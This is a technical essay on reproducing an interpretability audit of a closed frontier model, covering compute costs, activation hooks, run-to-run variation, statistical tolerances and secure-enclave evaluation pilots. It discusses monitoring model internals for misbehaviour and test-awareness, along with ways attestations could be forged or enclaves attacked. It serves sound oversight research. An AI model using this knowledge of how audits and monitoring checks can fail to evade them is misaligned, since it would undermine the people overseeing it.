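Anthropic keeps the size of Mythos Preview private, so these estimates use a stand-in with 744 billion weights, about the size of the open model GLM-5.1. The stand-in takes up 744 GB at 8 bits per weight and 1,488 GB at 16 bits. Nvidia's H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them holds 1,128 GB. The 8-bit version fits on one server with 384 GB to spare, and the 16-bit version needs two servers. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test that read GLM-5.1's activations on eight H200s, so one server is a realistic minimum. The reviewer should use the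 developer's original precision, because rounding the weights changes the activations.

Saved activations can take up far more space than the model. If each token produces 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes at a given layer, a billion tokens produce

$$10^9 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 16.4 \text{ TB}$$

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports a measurement close to this estimate. The company saved activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. The activations took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token, compared with 16 KB in the formula.

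### The cost of a re-run

Recounting the 6.5% takes little computing because the verbalizer reads only one activation per turn. Anthropic ran about 2,300 investigations but doesn't give the number of tokens or model turns in each. If each has 50,000 tokens and 20 model turns (both guesses), the reviewer has to run 115 million tokens through the model. That takes about 2.3 hours at the 14,000 tokens per second Goodfire reached on an eight-GPU server. The 46,000 saved activations take up only 0.75 GB.

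The verbalizer then describes each activation. It is a modified copy of the model, so it needs its own 744 GB, either on a second server or on the first once the activations are saved. Generating text is slower than reading it because a model can process many input tokens in parallel but generates output one token at a time. At an assumed 200 tokens per description and 1,000 tokens per second, the descriptions take about two and a half hours. Grading adds a little more time, so the whole recount fits in a working day.

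Steering costs more because the model has to write every conversation afresh, and the reviewer needs enough conversations to see an effect. To detect a rise in misbehaviour from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$, each condition needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

conversations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real effect. For a rise from 2% to 4%, $n$ is about 1,140. Anthropic's three steering directions, three controls and an unsteered baseline make seven conditions, or about 8,000 conversations. If the model writes 20,000 tokens in each, that's about 44 hours on one server at the same assumed speed, plus the time the AI investigators need to write their side.

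### The cost of a rebuild

A new probe or steering direction needs only a few thousand prompts, but a new dictionary needs billions of tokens. Google DeepMind has published the best record of the compute and storage that dictionaries require. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 dictionaries on the open Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion weights. They used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (23 petabytes) of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion weights, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes.

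A reviewer needs less than those totals, because the two releases cover many layers of several models, while Anthropic's dictionary covers one layer of one model. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their dictionaries on 4 to 8 billion tokens and the largest on 16 billion. Activations for 8 billion tokens from one layer of the stand-in take up about 131 TB, less than 1% of Gemma Scope's total. Collecting them at Goodfire's speed would take 6.6 days on one server, or 16 hours on ten.

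Training the dictionary then takes longer than collecting its data. In Gemma Scope, one training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so training on eight billion tokens takes about a day. The work per step grows with the length of each activation and the number of features. Increasing the activation length from Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 numbers to 8,192, and the dictionary from 131,000 features to a million, multiplies the work per step by about 18. A frontier-scale dictionary would therefore need nearly 19 days on the same chips, though current hardware is several times faster. Academic experiments are much smaller. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on a single GPU for a language-model dictionary.

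A reviewer who wants several seeds has to repeat the training but can reuse the stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained extra seeds for one configuration of several types of dictionary, so outsiders can see how much features vary between runs.

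McDougall and colleagues also saved time on the chat versions of the models by continuing to train the base models' dictionaries on chat data instead of starting from scratch. A reviewer could similarly start from Anthropic's dictionary, but the new dictionary would inherit many of its features, so finding the disputed feature there would prove very little.

Findings that depend on tools spanning several layers are harder to reproduce, because a tool's weight count grows with the square of the number of layers it spans. Google DeepMind trained tools spanning every layer only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights.

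Training a new verbalizer is probably the most expensive item for Mythos Preview. Standard training stores four numbers per weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages that the training algorithm keeps. At 2 bytes per number, that is about 6 TB for the stand-in. If the reconstructor is the same size, the two need about 12 TB, or 85 H200s, not counting working memory. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, two weeks on 96 GPUs would cost about $100,000, while collecting activations as Goodfire did would cost about $1,400. The reviewer could reduce the cost by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest fixed, but a different result might then be due to the change in training method.

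| Work on the 744-billion-weight stand-in | Grade | Hardware | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount the 6.5% from saved transcripts | Re-run | One or two eight-GPU servers | Under a day |
| Repeat the steering with controls | Re-run | One server | About two days, plus the investigators |
| New probe or steering direction | Rebuild | One server | Hours |
| New dictionary for one layer | Rebuild | One to ten servers, 131 TB of disk | One to seven days to collect, then days to weeks per seed |
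| New verbalizer | Rebuild | About 85 GPUs or more | Weeks (a guess) |
| Rewritten audit scenarios | Independent test | The developer's ordinary service | Days |
| Copy of the model trained to mark tests | Independent test | About 43 GPUs | Days (a guess) |

### Software for a model spread over many GPUs

Researchers usually read activations with hooks, small functions attached to a layer that copy or change its activations as it runs. This is simple on one GPU. A frontier model runs on serving software that divides it among many GPUs and processes many requests at once, and Goodfire describes how this interferes with hooks. The software splits long prompts into chunks and joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, so the hook has to track which activation belongs to which conversation. Each GPU holds only a slice of a layer, so a hook in the wrong place copies only part of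 the activations. Goodfire modified the open-source server SGLang and placed its hook just after the GPUs combine their results.

A hook placed at the wrong token, like a probe read at the wrong layer, may cause no error message. Anthropic's count reads a single token per turn, so a hook that is off by one token could spoil the whole measurement.

Several open tools can read and steer a model's activations. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for the vLLM server, does this for models with up to a trillion weights. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples on GLM-5 in under six minutes, using 20 GPUs. In their single-GPU test, it was 8 times faster than the standard Hugging Face library and about 45 times faster than TransformerLens, a common research tool. It was also about 10 times faster than the current vLLM version of nnsight, a more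 flexible tool, though a newer version of nnsight matched it. The developers acknowledge that they ran these benchmarks on the cluster they had optimised for.

The plugin handles only the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, and anything else requires editing its source code. *vLLM Hook*, another plugin, also covers attention patterns. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, likewise found that existing tools support models on several GPUs less well than models on one, and built a steering system for models on several.

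Hooks also slow the model down. vLLM normally records the GPU operations for generating a token once, then replays them for later tokens. Hooks do not run during a replay, so vLLM-Lens has to turn replay off. In one of McCann-Sayles and Verma's comparisons, this raised the time for the same job from 0.45 to 1.57 seconds, and secure hardware added about a third more. Replay mainly speeds up text generation, so losing it should slow steering much more than having the model read saved transcripts.

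A reviewer can't use these tools on Mythos Preview as they are, because they only work with models that vLLM supports. Anthropic would have to adapt them or, more realistically, provide the code it used. That code also contains settings that published accounts leave out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) re-tested six public dictionaries for the open model Qwen3-8B. The release that contains them discards unusually large activations but does not specify the cut-off, so the re-test had to try 5, 10 and 20 times the median size, which would have been unnecessary with the original script.

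The reviewer may also need help from the engineer who wrote the code. Goodfire notes that some internal fields in SGLang change meaning depending on whether the server is reading a prompt or writing a reply, and an outsider could easily lose days working that out. Charnock and colleagues worry that outside evaluations strain developers' staff, and suggest appointing one person as liaison. For an interpretability finding, that person should be someone who ran the original experiment.

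The developer's code could contain the mistake the reviewer is looking for. To check, the reviewer can run the code on a small open model and compare the activations with those from an independent tool such as vLLM-Lens. The reviewer can also set the steering strength to zero and confirm that the results match those of the unsteered model.

### Why repeated runs differ

Even with the same checkpoint, code and prompts, two runs rarely give identical numbers. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to $10^{20}$, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation in language models to batching. The number of requests a server processes together changes from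 moment to moment, and this changes the order of addition.

Thinking Machines sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model. The model was set to always choose its most likely next token, but it gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Modified software that always adds numbers in the same order produced 1,000 identical answers, but it slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42.

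Many large models are mixtures of experts, which adds another source of variation. Each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts, and when one is full, a token may go to another. Its activations can therefore depend on other people's requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared runs of three open models on different hardware and found more harmless noise in the mixture-of-experts model. With mixed GPU types, that noise was hard to distinguish from a small change in the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. With matching GPUs and software, the change could be detected after a few thousand tokens.

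Numerical precision and software also affect the results. For the mixture-of-experts model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching from vLLM to the Hugging Face library caused differences about as large as storing part of the model's working memory at 8 bits. They also cite tests in which some companies' versions of Kimi K2 were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools.

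Sampling is easier to control. Models usually choose each token partly at random, but a reviewer who knows the random seed can reproduce the same choices. When Karvonen and colleagues fed in the original text and predicted each next token with the same seed, more than 98% matched. A fresh run would still diverge from the original, because each changed token affects everything after it. If 2% of tokens differ independently, a 100-token reply has a 13% chance of being identical. This is another reason to recount the 6.5% from the original transcripts.

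Exact reproduction may still be possible if the developer keeps good records. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced outputs to the last bit, even across different Nvidia GPUs, given the right information about the original run. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for deterministic inference, instead requires everyone to use the same type of GPU. Emulation on an ordinary processor is slow, so at frontier scale it suits spot checks better than a full re-run. The developer should log the GPU type, software versions, seeds and the composition of each batch, because it can't recover most of these later.

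Karvonen and colleagues also offer a cheap way to check that two runs match closely enough. The developer multiplies each activation $h$ by a random matrix $P$ that shrinks it from thousands of numbers to a handful, and saves the result. The reviewer later does the same with their own activation $\hat{h}$ and measures the distance

$$d = \| P h - P \hat{h} \|$$

A small distance means the two runs agree to within ordinary noise. With only two tokens, this fingerprint could detect a model compressed to 4 bits. If Anthropic had saved fingerprints with its audit, a reviewer could confirm that the checkpoint and precision match those of the original run, which a hash of the file can't establish. But a fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because anyone can feed the model other text and compute a valid fingerprint.

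### How large a gap counts

If Anthropic reports 6.5% and a reviewer gets 5%, they may not disagree at all. Suppose that the 6.5% came from 1,000 transcripts, each giving one independent verdict (an assumed size). The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.065 \times 0.935}{1000}} \approx 0.0078$$

or 0.78 percentage points. The 95% range is 1.96 times that on either side, so chance alone gives about 5.0% to 8.0%. If the reviewer draws a second sample of 1,000, both samples have this error, and the gap between them has to exceed $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.78 \approx 2.2$ points before it counts. A result of 5% would be unremarkable, but 4% or 9% would need an explanation.

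Anthropic counted turns, and turns from the same conversation tend to get similar verdicts. With $n$ turns in total, $m$ per transcript and a correlation of $\rho$ between turns in the same transcript, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 1,000 transcripts of 10 turns with $\rho = 0.3$, the 10,000 turns are equivalent to about 2,700 independent ones, and the tolerance is 1.3 points. A reviewer who treated all 10,000 as independent would set the tolerance at 0.7 points and find false disagreements.

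The 2.2-point tolerance assumes two separate samples, so it is too wide for a re-run on the same transcripts. Those results should differ only because of rounding, the verbalizer's random wording and the grader. If $b$ verdicts are positive only in the first run and $c$ only in the second, the gap between the two rates is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. If 20 of 1,000 verdicts change, the tolerance is 0.9 points, so a re-run that returned 5% would point to a real difference in the checkpoint, settings or code.

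A rebuild needs a wider tolerance because a new verbalizer may give a different rate simply because it comes from a different training run. Suppose the developer trained three and got 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%. With only three results, a fourth would have to differ from their average by about 5 points to fall outside the expected range, so even 2% wouldn't contradict the developer's results. Ten runs with the same spread would narrow the tolerance to about 2.4 points, but they would cost about a million dollars at the estimate above.

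The reviewer and the developer should agree on the tolerance before anyone sees the new result. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs by pooling runs from several configurations they considered acceptable, but they left the Hugging Face runs out of their main analysis of the mixture-of-experts model because those runs differed too much. Leaving them out was a judgement, and in a dispute each side would have a reason to make such judgements in its own favour.

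### The time reviewers get

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually apply existing methods but lack the time to design new ones, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests.

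In a week, a reviewer could recount the 6.5% if Anthropic had packaged the code and data beforehand and an engineer were available. Even that would be doubtful if the reviewer had to spend the first three days getting hooks to work. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI. In twenty business days, a reviewer could run the steering experiment with their own controls, a direct probe and a set of rewritten scenarios. They might also have time for one new dictionary if they started collecting activations in the background on the first day. They probably wouldn't have time for a new verbalizer, and certainly not for several.

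Charnock and colleagues point out that longer evaluations need more staff oversight and can delay a release, and that the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators end up testing the wrong version. These objections are strongest before release. A dispute over a published finding concerns a fixed checkpoint, so the reviewer can take longer without delaying a release, though the developer's engineers still have to set aside time. A developer that plans to use a finding to justify a release can save time by preparing the package for reviewers during the original experiment, when the settings are still easy to record.

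## Secure enclaves

To run any of these analyses, the reviewer's code and the developer's weights must be on the same computer. The operator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. If Anthropic ran the server, it could read a reviewer's hidden prompts and could, in principle, load a different model from the one it named. If the reviewer ran it, the reviewer could copy the weights of Mythos Preview. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read, would remove these risks if it worked perfectly.

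### From start-up to shutdown

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. In the design that Google and its partners used, described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the processor generates a fresh key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts what it writes to disk. An administrator who copies the memory or removes the disk gets only encrypted data.

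Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate from the CPU, so the protection has to cover both. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Mythos Preview, describes one arrangement with an enclave on the CPU, another on the GPU and an encrypted channel between them. The GPU decrypts data only in its own private memory and encrypts the results before sending them back. It also turns off debugging features such as memory dumps, which could expose the model. An interpretability reviewer wants to see the activations held in that private memory, so the code that reads them has to run inside the enclave as part of the agreed software.

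Both sides then need to know which software the enclave is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A common way to combine the hashes is

$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(\text{layer}_i)\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. Changing one byte in any layer changes the final value $m$, called the measurement. The processor signs it with its private key $k$:

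$$A = \text{Sign}_k(m, \, pk, \, r)$$

This signed report is the attestation. The reviewer sends the random number $r$ just beforehand, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The enclave has just generated the public key $pk$. If the reviewer encrypts a message to that key, only this enclave can read it, even if another machine relayed the report.

The reviewer needs to connect the measurement to readable code to know what it represents. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that it always produces a bit-for-bit identical file, the reviewer can compile the software and calculate the measurement it should have. The developer does the same, or either side can rely on someone it trusts to do it. But the processor's microcode and firmware are closed, so the reviewer has to trust Intel or AMD for them. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer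 gets the same firmware, which makes it poorly suited to targeting one reviewer, and that a reviewer can refuse outdated versions.

When both sides are satisfied, they upload their material over encrypted connections. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the reviewer sends prompts and analysis code. Either side may redact part of its code if a tool can show that the hidden lines call only functions on an approved list. A model's code is mostly ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying arrays, that can't send data anywhere, so a reviewer can accept hidden lines of that kind without seeing the model's design. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve it and releases only the outputs they agreed on. Then it shuts down and destroys the memory key.

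The measurement taken at start-up does not cover weights that arrive later. For those, a program inside the enclave has to hash the files itself. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol in which the enclave signs a statement that ties together hashes of the model $M$, the audit code and data $C$, and the result $R$:

$$A_{M,\,C \to R} = \text{Sign}_k\big(m, \, H(M), \, H(C), \, H(R)\big)$$

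An enclave can show a reviewer which checkpoint produced which number without anyone handing over the checkpoint file, which is probably the most useful thing it can do when a finding is disputed. But to connect that checkpoint to Anthropic's 6.5%, the reviewer would need a hash that Anthropic recorded when it ran the original experiment.

### The pilots

OpenMined, which develops software for sharing data privately, ran a small trial in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own, and UK AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a confidential test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the participants, all on one call, agreed on the computation and ran it in 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, computing and returning the result took 71 seconds,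 about 4% of that time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), which describes the same trial, says the evaluation itself took under two hours, which is consistent with this. The trial mainly tested whether a government body and a company could jointly approve a computation. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless for GPT-2 but would not be for a commercial model.

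Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype at the University of Cambridge on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, without GPUs. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Processing 100,000 tokens cost \$5.80 in the enclave, \$2.61 on similar processors outside it and \$0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounted for the rest of the gap. They had to compress the model to 4 bits, and it scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the GPU version at higher precision. A reviewer of an interpretability finding couldn't accept that compression, since it changes the activations.

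In June 2026, McCann-Sayles and Verma described how Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested interpretability tools in a secure enclave. The test ran vLLM-Lens, the UK AISI plugin, on the open model GLM-5.1 across eight H200 GPUs. It also tried out controls on who could run what and which data could leave the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma reported that the enclave caused a slowdown of 33 to 38%, but they have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform used in the test. According to OpenMined, Alejandro Tlaie did this line of research at Pour Demain and has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September. In 2025, he and Farrell argued for outside evaluation of model internals.

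On August 27, 2026, Google announced a pilot in which AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, tested the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with hazard prompts from MLCommons, a benchmark consortium. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered subjects such as chemical weapons and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, and its own staff graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. The model ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies.

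Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, claim that double-blind evaluation removes the choice between exposing the prompts and exposing the weights. In the more cautious technical paper, Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini relied on some proprietary code that they could not replace with open-source parts during the project, so nobody outside Google could check all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The operating system is open source, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because the build requires Google's private signing keys. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation.

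| Pilot | Model | Hardware | What the reviewer received | What was really secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | One H100 | Answers to a benchmark | Nothing |
| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits | Amazon processors | Benchmark scores | Nothing |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Eight H200s | Activations | Nothing about the weights, which are public |
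| Google, AVERI and Singapore AISI, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | One H100 | Replies in text | Weights and prompts |

The uninspected code could try to send the prompts out, though the rest of the enclave's software should block that. It could also return something other than the model's real output, and nothing else in the enclave would catch it. Attestation would show only that the same unknown code ran each time. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that with any proprietary software, the outsider learns only that something with a given hash is running and has to trust the developer about everything else.

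Imamura proposes a way to certify code without showing the reviewer its source. One enclave compiles the source code $S$ and signs the pair $(H(S), m_B)$, where $H(S)$ is a hash of the source and $m_B$ is the measurement of the compiled program. Another enclave runs automated checks on the same source and signs $(H(S), \text{verdict})$. The reviewer confirms that both statements contain the same $H(S)$ and that the running program has the measurement $m_B$, which shows that it was built from the checked source. Imamura demonstrated this with a standard security scanner on Python code. Such a scanner can find dangerous operations, but showing that Gemini's serving code returns the model's actual output would take a much stronger check. Imamura also warns that a developer could run many checks and show only the favourable ones, so the reviewer should decide which checks to require.

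### Where the slowdown comes from

Inside an enclave, the GPU computes at nearly its normal speed. The delay comes from the encrypted link between the GPU and the processor that gives it instructions. vLLM's replay of recorded instructions keeps that traffic low, but vLLM-Lens turns it off. McCann-Sayles and Verma timed the same job with and without the enclave's protection:

| Set-up | Unprotected | Protected | Added time |
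|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 0.049 s (11%) |
| Replay off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 0.525 s (33%) |
| Replay off, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 0.601 s (38%) |

Turning replay off made the enclave's extra time about eleven times larger, and the hooks added little more. On GLM-5.1 itself, the enclave added 6.7% to the running time with replay on and 33.4% with hooks. The 38% figure seems to come from a run on a different model, so 33% is the better estimate for a model the size of GLM-5.1.

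Together, the enclave and the loss of replay made a job with hooks take 4.9 times as long as an ordinary one. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping replay on for every layer without a hook. That would speed up the 6.5% recount, because the verbalizer reads one layer, but not Anthropic's steering experiment, which changes every layer. A 33% slowdown would lengthen the steering re-run on the 744-billion-weight stand-in from 44 hours to about 59.

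Estimates for newer GPUs differ. NVIDIA claims minimal overhead, based on its own tests with the model Qwen 3.5. Tinfoil (2026) found almost no public measurements beyond a single GPU of the H100's generation, and no benchmarks for Blackwell, the next generation. Phala, another vendor of enclave computing, measured losses of 13 to 22% when dense models generated text on NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell chip, and up to 25% with mixture-of-experts models. With the same software, a slower chip, the RTX Pro 6000, lost only about 10%. Phala attributes the difference to the encrypted link, which takes up a larger share of the time when a faster GPU speeds up everything else.

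The slowdown will be greatest for work that moves a lot of data. The recount stores less than 1 GB of activations, but training a new dictionary for the stand-in takes about 131 TB, all of which must cross the encrypted link unless the dictionary trains on the same GPUs that produce the activations.

### Combining activations with a closed model

No one has published a case in which an outside reviewer used an enclave to reproduce an interpretability finding about a closed frontier model. Google's pilot protected closed weights but returned only text, and Pour Demain's test returned activations but used weights that anyone can download.

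Secure enclaves for this work mainly lack software and agreement. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave with a standard interface for reading a model's internals. It describes the hardware layer as ready for production but says that someone still needs to build and test the interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise identifies a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist. The 2025 guide from Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not address the problem because interpretability research is outside its scope.

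To recount the 6.5% in an enclave, the two sides would have to run the checkpoint, the verbalizer and the counting script inside it. The AI grader would have to run there too, unless the verbalizer's descriptions could leave the enclave for grading. Each component needs its own hash, and the grader and verbalizer need fixed settings. At 16 bits, the stand-in's checkpoint alone fills more than one eight-GPU server, which is beyond the scale of any of the pilots.

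A misplaced hook is even harder to notice inside an enclave. A reviewer could catch one by including the four examples that Anthropic printed in its system card. If the enclave's descriptions of those turns were very different from the printed ones, the reviewer would know to check the set-up for mistakes before trusting the count.

### Attacks and trust

An enclave reduces the number of parties a reviewer has to trust, but not to zero. Trask and colleagues say its guarantee holds unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google on several points where a neutral cloud would have separated the roles. That was reasonable for a pilot that used benchmark prompts, but a reviewer of a disputed finding should ask for a cloud that the developer doesn't own and an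 attestation that the reviewer's own software can verify.

The guarantee also fails if someone extracts a chip's signing key, because they could then sign a report for software that never ran. Schnabl and colleagues list several kinds of attack on enclaves, including a 2025 memory-aliasing attack by De Meulemeester and colleagues. In such an attack, two memory addresses secretly point to the same physical cells, so a program outside the enclave can reach data inside it. Someone with physical access to the server can also place a device between the processor and its memory and record the encrypted traffic. An operator may even learn something without reading the memory, by watching which parts the enclave accesses while it splits a prompt into tokens.

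The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, describes enclaves as a useful extra layer of defence that makes attacks harder, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It also notes that the technology lacks security certifications.

In a dispute about a model, the people with physical access to the machine may well be those the enclave is supposed to keep out. If the enclave sits in Anthropic's building, the weights are as safe as before, but a sceptic could say that Anthropic had the means to forge the attestation. Moving it to the reviewer's building makes the attestation more convincing but puts the weights at greater risk. A commercial data centre that has guards and cameras and that neither side controls is better for both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that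 recommends enclaves for protecting the weights of dangerous models, but only if they include protection against physical attacks.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that others can choose which attestation to believe. This makes forgery harder and leaks easier. Suppose two kinds of enclave each have an independent probability $p$ of being broken. A forger who has to fool a reviewer checking both succeeds with probability $p^2$, while a thief who needs either one succeeds with probability

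$$1 - (1-p)^2 \approx 2p$$

With $p = 5\%$, these are 0.25% and 9.75%. For frontier weights, most developers would probably refuse that trade.

### Chips and clusters

elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs had no enclave support as of about April 2026, and that Anthropic trains and runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's own chips and Nvidia GPUs. If Anthropic took the Mythos Preview activations on TPUs, it would have to move the model to Nvidia hardware for an enclave review. The switch in hardware and software would add numerical noise, so Anthropic and the reviewer would first need to run a small sample on the original chips and agree on how much difference to expect.

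On supported chips, existing software needs few changes. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that current enclaves can hold a whole virtual machine that behaves much like an ordinary one, so developers no longer have to write special programs for them. This helps explain why Pour Demain could use vLLM-Lens without modifying it.

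Secure enclaves are harder to run across clusters of GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves could not span several GPUs, but the GLM-5.1 test has since used one that spans eight. Trask and colleagues still list systems that span many machines as future work, and the guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't cover the security of links between GPUs. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about a model, and that this risk grows with cluster size.

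This limits rebuilds more than re-runs. Training a new verbalizer for the stand-in takes about 85 H200s, or eleven servers. Tinfoil reports working with a company called Workshop Labs to measure the overhead of post-training Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model, on several protected GPUs, so training in an enclave is possible in some form. But an outsider training an explainer on a closed model across eleven protected servers would go well beyond anything published.

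### Approving code in advance

A re-run suits an enclave well because the developer's script already exists, both sides can read it, and its output is a short list of numbers. The reviewer can also put a series of tests into one script, such as all the layers, strengths and controls for a steering experiment.

Secure enclaves are much less suited to follow-up work. A reviewer whose rebuilt dictionary lacks the "unsafe and risky code" feature, for example, has to choose each check based on the result of the last one. The participants in the 2024 trial needed 28 minutes to agree on one trivial computation. At that rate, forty analyses would take almost 19 hours of joint meetings, a large part of a short visit. Trask and colleagues found the same problem two years later, when legal agreements and code review delayed the Gemini pilot more than the computing did.

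Both OpenMined pilots let researchers write code against a mock version of the other side's material. Researchers can use a mock model with made-up weights to check that a hook runs, but its activations are meaningless, so they can't use it to choose a steering strength or see whether a probe is detecting the format of a prompt. An open model of similar design would be better for practice, though researchers would still need to adjust the settings on the real one.

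A developer could also approve a set of operations once, instead of approving each script. The reviewer could then read a given layer at a given token, or steer with a given vector at any strength up to a maximum, as often as needed, within limits on how much data leaves. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes an interface of this kind. The developer would have to choose the operations carefully, because a reviewer could combine them in ways it had not foreseen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that, for the most dangerous models, RAND recommends code that people have specified, audited and signed in advance, which leaves the least room for exploration on the models where outside checking matters most.

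*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a LessWrong post, describes putting an open language model inside an enclave to carry out an audit for parties who don't trust each other. The parties still have to agree on what the model may do. In an interpretability dispute, the model would also be another AI judge, when the reliability of AI judges is already part of the argument.

### Remote access without an enclave

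A developer can also give a reviewer access to a model's internals through an ordinary network service. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic project in the United States, does this for open models. Researchers use the nnsight library to describe an experiment, such as "take the output of this layer, add this vector and save the result", and the service runs it on its own GPUs and returns the saved values. The reviewer doesn't need large computers or code approval, and can try one idea after another.

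With an open model, the reviewer doesn't have to trust the operator much, because anyone who doubts a result can download the same weights and repeat it. With a closed model, the operator is the developer whose finding is in dispute. The reviewer can't tell whether the service has loaded the right checkpoint, and the developer can read every prompt. The developer could deal with part of this by publishing activation fingerprints like those Karvonen and colleagues proposed, and the reviewer could send the same inputs on different days to see whether the answers stay consistent. These checks would catch mistakes and careless substitutions but would not stop a developer determined to cheat.

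The paper on the 2024 trial suggested using nnsight inside an enclave, so that a researcher could propose an experiment without seeing the model's full architecture. This would combine the flexibility of a remote interface with proof of what ran, but no published pilot has tested it on a closed model.

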